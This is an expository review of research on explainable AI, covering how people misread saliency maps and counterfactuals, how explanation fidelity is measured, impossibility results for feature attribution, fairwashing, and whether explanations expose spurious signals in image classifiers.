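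In their third study, Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections. One replaced the colours with a bar chart, which gives long and short words the same space. This almost completely removed the effect of word length. The other lightened or darkened each word to offset the error predicted from the first study's ratings. Ratings then stayed level over time, but this study found no significant drift with ordinary colours either. Word length still distorted the ratings, though in a new way. Most of the other distortions remained under both corrections.

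These errors are small compared with the effect of colour, so they would rarely make a reader miss a strongly highlighted word. But they could make the less important of two similarly coloured words seem the more important, which matters to someone checking whether a sensitive word counted for more than a neutral one.

### What people can do with saliency maps

It is unclear how much these misreadings matter in practice. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of the 47 that compared people's performance with and without maps, 55% reported that the maps improved performance, 70% that they had no effect and 30% that they worsened it. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study could find different effects in different conditions. They also don't reflect the size of each effect, and Müller deliberately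 included studies of any quality, only about half of which reported a statistical analysis of performance.

How much the maps helped people depended heavily on the task and surprisingly little on the method that produced them. The maps helped most consistently when people had to detect a bug or bias in the system. They also helped people learn to distinguish very similar categories when researchers used the maps as feedback during training. They were little help to people who had to classify images themselves, including specialists looking at medical scans or sonar images of mines. Two studies reported a benefit for simple classification, but they compared the maps with random guessing.

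People judging the system usually benefited from maps only when it was wrong, while people judging the image benefited only when the system was right.

Müller describes three experiments in which participants had to predict a system's output, but each experiment required them to understand something different. Maps helped them when the system had a bias and when it correctly distinguished two similar types of leaf. Maps didn't help when the system kept confusing two similar categories, presumably because they looked almost the same for correct and incorrect predictions. As with the husky photograph, people had to guess what the system had done with the highlighted parts.

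Some of the drawbacks came from people inferring too much from maps that highlight image features. People tended to assume that highlighted features were relevant when the image was classified correctly and irrelevant when it was misclassified. When a map highlighted a sensible area, they tended to infer that the system was right.

### How the errors arise

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score, had to answer the same four questions from each, and then described how they had reached their answers. No single explanation could answer all four questions. When the information was missing, participants usually made an assumption about how the explanation worked and derived an answer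 from it, rather than saying that the information wasn't there.

Seven of the nine interviewees assumed that the features in a counterfactual must be the most important ones. A refused loan applicant who reasoned this way would wrongly conclude from a counterfactual that changed only the district that nothing else mattered, when income has just as large a weight. Four thought that a feature's attribution showed what would happen if its value changed. All nine ranked features from curves of how the applicant's score would change as each feature varied, although such a curve doesn't measure how much a feature contributed to the current score.

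The researchers call such explanations "leaky", after a programming term for a simplification that fails once people need to know what it hides. The same explanation can be self-contained for one reader's question and leaky for another's.

People also generalise from single cases. All nine interviewees assumed that one applicant's curves would apply to other applicants. To study how people form such general views, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, gave 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online a table of 16 loan requests with Shapley attributions, and left them to work out how the model behaved overall. Participants' belief that they understood the model fell after the researchers tested their understanding, which is typical of the illusion of explanatory depth.

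Chromik and colleagues suggest two reasons for the illusion. People turn a few examples into a general rule and notice its inconsistencies only when they have to spell it out. They also mistake knowing which features a model uses for knowing how those features work together. Someone who studied the attributions for all eight possible applications to the loan model would see debt raise or lower the score every time, and might well conclude that debt affects who gets a loan, although it never does. Chromik and colleagues also cite research in which even data scientists took the output of explanation tools at face value and failed to use it to uncover problems.

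Readers also mistake facts about the model for facts about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group considered only a list of factors. A second group was also told that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000. A third group was told all of this and given a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

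The third group was more willing than the others to recommend acting on the factors to raise Tom's salary, but it did not rate them as better predictors of salary than the second group did. The counterfactuals apparently changed people's beliefs about causes, although the system had learned only correlations. This could be an expensive mistake for a refused loan applicant, because a change that improves a credit score does not necessarily make the debt easier to repay.

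Readers' opinions of an explanation don't reliably show what they have learned from it. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* reports four experiments with 731 people. In the first, participants judged counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the system's decisions no more accurately with them. In the second, counterfactuals did improve the decisions participants made themselves, so the preference had some basis.

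### What reduces misreading

The simplest remedy is a warning. In a second experiment, Tešić and Hahn told people that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes, which weakened the effect of the counterfactuals. But such a warning addresses a single known error. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues argue in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) that nobody can list everything an explanation leaves out, and that a long list would overwhelm people.

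They propose pairing explanations so that each provides information the other lacks. The second should add plenty of new information but share enough with the first for people to connect them. A counterfactual and a local attribution make a good pair by this standard, while a counterfactual and a ranking of features for the whole model have too little in common. A counterfactual paired with a local attribution would have let the auditor correct the misreading of "district −1".

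The 2025 proposal was not tested with users, and the 2026 interviews cast doubt on whether pairing is enough. When the nine participants saw all three explanations together, they often settled on a favourite and kept using it for questions it couldn't answer. One participant wrongly ranked the features from the curves, saw that the attributions seemed to agree, and took this as proof that curves can be read that way. A chatbot that answered questions with a suitable explanation did not reliably correct such beliefs either, because it never told people why their inference was wrong.

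Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that compares each question with a prepared description of what the current explanation can show. If the explanation cannot answer the question, the chatbot explains why and then offers one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either attributions or curves for two credit applicants. Afterwards, participants answered questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that they recognised as unanswerable.

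| What participants had during practice | Attributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation and a short description of it | 29% | 16% |
| Also a chatbot that explained the limits | 50% | 34% |
| Also a chatbot that explained the limits and offered a second explanation | 66% | 61% |

The study in the first row repeats the main result of the 200-person study, this time with a neural network and a credit decision. It is not an independent replication, because all three researchers also worked on the earlier study. It shows that most of the misreading remains even when readers are told what an explanation conveys.

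The improvement from the chatbots is large, and participants did not achieve it by answering "cannot tell" to everything, since their accuracy on answerable questions about attributions also rose, from 68% to about 80% with either chatbot. But they had spent six or seven extra minutes asking at least ten questions. The chatbot's descriptions also included misreadings from the interviews that the test then asked about, so it is unknown whether the benefit extends to mistakes that nobody had anticipated. Nor is it known how long the benefit lasts, because the test came straight after the practice. Even with the best version, participants missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

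Xuan and colleagues recommend including unanswerable questions whenever researchers test an explanation. To test its letter to the refused applicant, the bank could ask whether heavy debts ever prevent people outside district A from getting a loan, as well as whether a different address would have changed the decision. Heavy debts never prevent this, but the letter gives no information about it, so an applicant who answers either yes or no has inferred more than the letter supports.

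## How can one tell whether an explanation is true of the system?

The researchers in those experiments knew that their explanations were accurate, but a bank that explains a complex model with LIME or a surrogate does not know whether its explanations are, and neither do the people who receive them. To find out, someone has to compare the explanation with what the system does, and different comparisons can give different answers.

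### Counting agreements

For a surrogate, the usual measure is simple. The developer runs both the system *b* and the surrogate *g* on a set of cases and counts how often they give the same decision:

fidelity = (number of cases where *g(x)* = *b(x)*) ÷ (number of cases)

The rule "approve if income is high" matches the loan model on six of the eight equally common applications, so its fidelity is 75%. But the model refuses six of the eight, so "refuse everyone" also has a fidelity of 75%, even though it contains no reasons. "Approve if the address is outside district A" scores 75% too. An auditor therefore can't tell from fidelity alone whether the model relies on income, address, both or neither.

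Counting approvals and refusals separately helps a little. The rule "refuse everyone" matches none of the model's approvals, while the income rule matches all of them and two-thirds of the refusals. But the address rule gets the same two figures as the income rule, so the auditor still would not know which input mattered.

A surrogate's average fidelity can also hide differences between groups. Suppose half of the bank's applicants belong to an ethnic minority and half to the majority. 80% of the minority applicants and 20% of the majority applicants live in district A, and the two groups do not differ in income or debt. The income rule mispredicts the decisions about high-income applicants in district A, who make up 40% of the minority and 10% of the majority. Its fidelity is therefore 60% for the minority and 90% for the majority.

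In all of these errors, the surrogate approves an applicant whom the model rejects. The surrogate's income rule approves half of each group, while the model approves 10% of the minority and 40% of the majority. Anyone who judged the bank by the surrogate would conclude that the bank treated the groups alike. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* that a surrogate misstates the gap in approval rates by exactly the difference between its average errors for the two groups. Here the surrogate's approval rate is 40 percentage points too high for the minority and 10 too high for the majority, and the difference of 30 points is the gap missing from its approval rates.

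Balagopalan and colleagues also measured fidelity gaps on four standard datasets. The table gives their results for LIME explanations of neural networks, in percentage points.

| What the network predicted | Groups | Average gap between groups | Worst-served group, below overall fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two, by sex | 20.6 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five, by race | 12.2 | 21.4 |
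| Death in intensive care | Two, by sex | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Two, by race | 2.4 | 0.9 |

Overall fidelity was above 85% throughout, so that figure alone would not have revealed the gaps in the first two rows. The gaps were much smaller when LIME explained a logistic regression, perhaps because LIME's own models are also linear. Shapley values had no gap when they covered every input, since they always add up to the model's output, but gaps appeared when the researchers shortened the explanation by keeping only some of the inputs. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest. Retraining LIME with extra weight on the cases it had got wrong narrowed but did not close the gaps on three of the datasets. Because these are benchmark datasets rather than systems in use, the results show that large gaps can occur but not how common they are.

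### Tests for feature attributions

An attribution does not predict decisions, so researchers cannot check it by counting how often it agrees with the system. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, points out that the true attributions are also unknown in most cases, so the available measures give only a rough idea of how one method compares with another. Researchers have therefore had to test the methods indirectly.

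One way is to destroy what a system has learned and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Maps of the plain gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, changed as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals, gave practically the same map however many layers they randomised. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. For a network trained this way on handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar pictures, so looking sensible is not evidence that a map is true of the system.

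If a saliency map stays the same when the network's weights are randomized, it can't help anyone find a fault in the network. Passing this test proves much less, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass. Failing it may not be conclusive either, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data and the task. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave a visibly different map for a random network.

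Another common test removes the inputs that an explanation marks as important and measures how far the system's score falls. A large fall doesn't by itself show that the explanation is true of the system. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, give an example from a system that looks for security flaws in program code. Deleting the 20% of words that a gradient map ranked highest cut the score by 72%, but deleting 20% of the words at random cut it by 88%.

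Code or photographs with pieces missing are unlike anything in the system's training data, and its score may collapse for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in a large collection of photographs, a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 77% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 64%, so most of the fall came from the images being unfamiliar, not from the loss of information.

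Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network after each removal. In this test, three widely used methods were no better at finding informative pixels than choosing pixels at random. Two others, which combine the maps of many noisy copies of an image, did far better.

Retraining also has a drawback, because it tests a different model. Suppose the bank's data also included a postcode that identified district A. If the bank deleted "district" and retrained, the new model could use the postcode without losing accuracy, and the bank might wrongly conclude that "district" had not mattered to the old model. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information has been removed. Removal can also leak information. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, reports that the shape of the removed area can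 reveal the answer, as a bird-shaped hole would in a photograph of a bird.

Testers come closest to knowing the correct explanation when they plant the reason for a decision themselves. He and colleagues trained networks to give a chosen label whenever a small mark appeared in the input, and saved copies of each network as it learned. As the network comes to depend on the mark, a faithful explanation should highlight more of it. In one example, the share of the mark that a gradient map highlighted had a correlation of 0.98 with the network's response, compared with 0.61 for LIME.

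A method that misses a planted mark is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere. Finding it shows only that the method can detect a compact signal that the network relies on heavily. Real reasons may be spread over hundreds of inputs or lie in their combinations, and the network with the mark is not the one that anybody wants to use. The test also assumes that the network learned at least part of the mark, since otherwise a faithful explanation would have no reason to highlight it. (Researchers also plant faults to see whether people can find them with an explanation, but that tests the people as well as the method.)

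These tests disagree about integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the bird in its maps after randomising several blocks of the network, although the signs of the attributions no longer matched the originals. Hooker and colleagues found the method no better than chance, but He and colleagues found that it worked well in the tests with planted marks and gradually changing models.

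### Choosing a test

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) advises researchers to use several measures and report where the results differ. This is sensible, but it leaves open which result an auditor should act on. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that the results differ because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to be accurate, but a list of important inputs does not specify what is being claimed about them.

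Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who has a low income, no heavy debt and an address in district A, and gives the address as its reason. One measure, called sufficiency, keeps the stated reason and changes everything else. With a high income, the applicant would score 0 and the bank would still refuse, so the explanation passes. Another measure, comprehensiveness, changes only the stated reason. Outside district A, the applicant would also score 0 and the bank would still refuse, so the explanation fails. Both results are correct, because the address was sufficient for the refusal but not necessary.

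Shanklin and colleagues proved that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third common measure can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They rewrote eight measures in a common form and found that the measures differ in which altered cases they compare, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. They argue that people must justify these choices by the explanation's purpose.

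One example is the notice that American lenders must send to refused applicants, giving the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points of risk, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method gives each of the first two factors 2 points, so a notice with room for two reasons names the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice would. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

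The notice is faithful if "principal reason" means a reason with a large share of the total, but unfaithful if it means the reason whose correction would help most. Shanklin and colleagues find that the American rules do not specify which meaning applies. They find grounds for comparing refused applicants with people who only just qualified, since the notice is supposed to show where an application fell short. The proposed procedure allows that comparison, but its published example makes the comparison with a much stronger applicant.

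### Why methods disagree

Explanation methods conflict for much the same reason. For the first applicant, LIME and the Shapley value would give debt opposite signs, and both would be right. LIME would recover the loan model's own weight for debt, −1, because more debt lowers the score. The Shapley value is +0.5 because this applicant, who has no heavy debt, has less debt than average.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. One interviewee had seen two explanations disagree on whether bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations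 to 24 data scientists online. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

A single method can also give conflicting results when developers retrain a model. If two inputs are closely correlated, a model can rely on either and be about equally accurate, and chance in training may decide which. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found unstable rankings of overall importance in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their credit example, the most important feature switches between income and the ratio of debt to income when the lender retrains the model on the same data. They prove that no ranking can be faithful to each such model, stay the same after retraining and order every feature.

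One recommendation is to average the attributions from 25 or more models and report features as tied when the average cannot separate them. This suits a researcher who wants to know what the data support. But a refused applicant needs to know what the model that assessed the application relied on, and the average may not be true of that model.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attribution can answer a specific question about a model, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline set of cases. A method is linear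 if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function.

Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide which of two ways a model behaves near a given case. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of recognising the first, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that for every possible rule for reading the attribution,

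specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin already achieves equality, since both values are then 0.5. The attribution therefore guarantees nothing beyond guessing.

A model with one input shows why. Two lenders score applicants on income alone. Each gives a score of 5 to an applicant who earns £30,000, and each lender's average score across all applicants is 4. Completeness therefore requires the attribution for income to be 5 − 4 = +1 in both cases. But around £30,000, the first lender's score could rise with income while the second's falls, provided that their scores at other incomes keep the averages equal. The proof generalises this by constructing, for any behaviour near a case and any attribution, a model that has both.

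The theorem assumes that the input can vary over a range around the case and that part of the baseline lies outside that range. It also assumes that the possible models include some that behave one way near the case and another way further from it, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Neither assumption holds for the loan model, because its inputs are only ever 0 or 1 and it is linear. Someone who knows it is linear can work out the weight for district from the attribution, since −1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = −2.

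The theorem concerns the least favourable model, so attributions might still work well on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

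Their alternative is to choose a question and then query the model directly. For example, to find out whether slightly changing an input affects the output, a tester can vary that input many times and check. For a model with ten inputs whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of real effects with no false alarms. A regulator with access to the model could do this, but a refused applicant could not. A counterfactual explanation describes the result of a single query, so anyone with access can verify it by submitting the altered application.

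### Should the explanation be the model?

Rudin goes further and argues that, because of the limits of fidelity, people should make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched a model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and someone deciding a single case can't tell whether the explanation is wrong in that case.

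Rudin argues that a surrogate model can match a system's decisions without explaining them correctly, because it may reach them in a different way. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Both inputs are correlated with race in the available data, so a surrogate that used race could imitate such a model quite well, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model itself used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it concluded from a surrogate that COMPAS depended on race.

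Rudin also argues that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. In a project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly.

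The claim that explanations must be wrong holds for surrogates that stand in for a whole opaque model, but an explanation can cover less than the whole model. It is exactly true, for example, that the bank would have approved the same application from outside district A, and saying so does not require a copy of the model. A surrogate can even match every decision and still be simpler than the original, as "Approve if income is high and the address is outside district A" does for the loan model without mentioning debt. Rudin could fairly answer that the bank should then use that rule and discard the formula, but this answer doesn't work when no short rule performs nearly as well as the system.

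How often a readable model can match an opaque one in accuracy depends on the data. Krishna and colleagues give the usual defence of post hoc methods: deep neural networks are often more accurate than simpler models. Image recognition is the clearest case. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains there, but argues that developers can build some kinds of interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy. Limiting a model's length can also reduce its accuracy. Rudin favours short models for tables of data partly because people can keep only about seven things in mind, but if fifty inputs each carry some independent information, a model that uses seven must lose some of it. If an opaque system missed fewer tumours than any readable one, rejecting it would harm patients, and the argument about fidelity does not justify that harm. Rudin accepts that such a case may exist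 but had not met one in years of work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

An interpretable model solves the problem of fidelity but not the others. In the 200-person study by Xuan and colleagues, participants understood the raw formula or tree less well than any other explanation. Retraining can also change a readable model. Caraker and colleagues calculate that lasso, a common way of fitting short linear models, gives all the weight to one of two correlated inputs and none to the other, so the bank's published reasons might change with the next version. Still, for lending and criminal justice, where the data are mostly tables of meaningful features, Rudin's evidence is strong enough that developers who want to use an opaque model should have to show how much accuracy a readable one would lose.

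### Explanations from the party under audit

The errors described so far are accidental, but a company can also construct an explanation to hide its system's reliance on a sensitive attribute, which researchers call fairwashing. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, treats it as a risk of all post hoc explanations. Fairwashing can be done without a false statement. The bank could send an auditor the rule "approve if income is high" and truthfully report a fidelity of 75%, and the auditor would see a rule that approves both groups equally often.

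An auditor should treat an explanation from the audited company as an unverified claim. A high fidelity figure from the company does not verify it, because the company also chose the test cases. The auditor needs to run the system on other cases, calculate fidelity for each group, and confirm that the system under test is the one that decides real applications. The court's expert in the Austrian credit case asked for other people's scores for a similar reason.

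Popoola and Sheppard maintain that post hoc methods can never certify that a system's reasoning is fair. Finding a fault is easier than certifying that there is none. An auditor with access to the loan model can prove that it uses the address if two applications that differ only in the district get different results. But when a system has thousands of inputs, no practical number of tests with identical results would prove that the address never matters. An auditor who has only the company's explanations cannot prove that the model uses the address or that it ignores it.

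## Can explanations reveal faults that nobody suspected?

An auditor has to suspect that the loan model uses the applicant's address before testing for it. Many faults are harder to guess. A system may rely on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Test accuracy often won't reveal this, because the test cases tend to come from the same source as the training data and contain the same signal.

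Three well-known cases seem to show that explanations can reveal faults that nobody suspected. Researchers planted the fault in the first case and discovered existing faults in the other two.

### Snow, asthma and X-ray markers

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

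At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After they saw LIME explanations of the same ten predictions, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. So at least 13 students named the snow only after seeing the explanations. But the classifier's two mistakes were a strong clue, and no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations.

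The same paper includes an experiment with a fault that nobody had planted. A classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism had learned to rely on email headers and authors' names. It scored 94.0% on test posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects, while a version trained on cleaned data scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the fault. They showed explanations from both classifiers side by side to crowdworkers who did not know about it, and most of them picked the classifier that did better on the web pages. The explanations consisted of words, which helped because anyone can see that an email header has nothing to do with religion.

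The pneumonia case was a real discovery, but it came from reading an interpretable model rather than from a post hoc explanation. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. A neural network was the most accurate, but a less accurate model made of readable rules learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern was present in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home.

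The team assumed the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they decided not to use the network on patients because they worried about similar problems they didn't know about. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to data on 14,199 patients from the project. This model calculates a separate risk score for each input, and for a few pairs of inputs, and shows each score as a graph. The graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) adds heart disease to the list and notes that the old rules included neither chest pain nor heart disease. A readable model can therefore reveal one fault in the data and miss others.

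People noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew about asthma. Caruana points out that the rule is right for some purposes. An insurer that wants to predict how many patients will die, given the care they normally get, should keep it. Whether a pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for, and people can't learn that by examining the model.

In the COVID-19 case, researchers had reason to suspect the faults they discovered. Several groups had reported systems that detected the disease in chest X-rays, but these groups had taken the positive images from one source and the negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and found that the networks lost half of their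 predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

Saliency maps then suggested what the networks were relying on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The researchers also trained generative networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and vice versa, and these networks often added or removed the same markers. Swapping the markers between positive and negative X-rays changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

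How the data were collected and the poor results at other hospitals had already indicated that something was wrong, and the explanations helped to identify it. Tests at other hospitals alone would not have been enough. DeGrave and colleagues found that the networks also used the patient's position in the image, which differed between positive and negative cases in both of their datasets, and a network that relies on position can do well on new data for the wrong reason.

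### Planting a signal and hiding it from the reader

In each of these cases, someone had a clue before looking at the explanations or could read the model directly. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when there is no such clue. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

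The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. To make a network faulty, they added a signal to the training images of one class, such as the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The signal was a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They classed the tag and stripes as visible signals and the blur as non-visible.

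A network does not necessarily use a signal just because it is there, so the researchers measured its reliance with a spurious score. They took images that did not contain the signal and that the network did not assign to the chosen class *j*. Then they added the signal and calculated the share that moved into that class:

spurious score = P(class *j* with the signal | not class *j* without it)

A network counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

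They then compared saliency maps in three ways:

- The known-signal measure compares the faulty network's map for an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value means that an engineer who looks at the right image will see the fault.
- The unknown-signal measure compares the faulty network's map with a normal network's map, both for an image without the signal. A high value means that the faulty network looks normal to an engineer who has only ordinary images.
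- The false-alarm measure compares the same two networks on an image that contains the signal. A high value means that the map looks much the same whether or not the network uses the signal, so an engineer may suspect a normal network.

All three use a standard index of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays. Two other methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, gave results close to those of the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image.

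| Measure | Better if | Tag: plain gradient | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: plain gradient | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | High | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal | Low | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Low | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they were nearly useless for the blur. Results for the stripes resembled those for the tag. Guided backpropagation found the tag best but also had the worst false-alarm value. Its maps barely changed when researchers randomised a network's weights, so it probably highlights a conspicuous tag whether or not the network uses it. The other methods also tended to highlight the tag in normal networks.

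For the unknown tag, the plain gradient's value of 0.37 means that the faulty and normal networks produced quite different maps. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault. The value alone doesn't establish this, but the conclusion makes sense for the engineer in their example, who has only one network and no normal one to compare it with. Maps from two normal networks may also differ.

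They also tested two other kinds of explanation. One was TCAV, the concept-based method, in which a tester supplies example images of a concept and measures how strongly that concept influences the network's prediction of a class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it did not detect the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps. But when the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between faulty and normal networks.

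The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For an X-ray with a tag, the faulty network's top-ranked images were more likely to have tags too. They were also more likely to belong to the same class as the X-ray, which could make the faulty network look sound to someone who hadn't noticed the tags.

### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

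| What participants saw | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants were not warned, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, a statistically significant effect. The researchers still call the explanations ineffective, because these participants did not conclusively reject the classifier. Only participants who were warned and saw TCAV scores did so, giving it a median rating of 2.

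The word "ineffective" is fair if the purpose of an explanation is to stop people from deploying a faulty system. At least half of the unwarned participants in each explanation group rated the faulty classifier 3, the middle of the scale, or higher. But with SmoothGrad and TCAV, unwarned participants rated the normal classifier 4 and the faulty one 3, so they could distinguish the two to some extent. The influential training images lowered both ratings to 3, which looks more like general caution than detection. A drop from 4 to 3 could be enough to catch the fault if a hospital orders more tests whenever its reviewers are undecided, but it makes no difference if the hospital installs anything that reviewers don't reject.

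Medians on a five-point scale are also crude, since a few people can move them by a whole point. Among warned participants who saw only predictions, the faulty classifier got a higher median than the normal one.

Even a very clear explanation may not be enough to reveal a fault. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave people with machine-learning experience two models that were supposed to detect buses and trains. The researchers had trained one of them on mislabelled images, so it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. Participants had to say which model was more likely to be right about a given image. They chose correctly 67.8% of the time without explanations and 75.6% of the time with artificial "oracle" maps designed to point to the answer, but the improvement was not significant.

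The oracle maps did help people describe the fault. Of those who saw them, 41.7% mentioned the false detections of other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of those who saw no explanations and 12.5% of those who saw real saliency maps. The study was too small to rule out modest benefits, but it suggests people can notice a fault without making better decisions.

### Why checking is easier than finding

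Adebayo and colleagues note that earlier successes often involved signals the researchers already knew about or suspected. This may also explain why Müller's review found that saliency maps help people detect bugs while other studies found little benefit.

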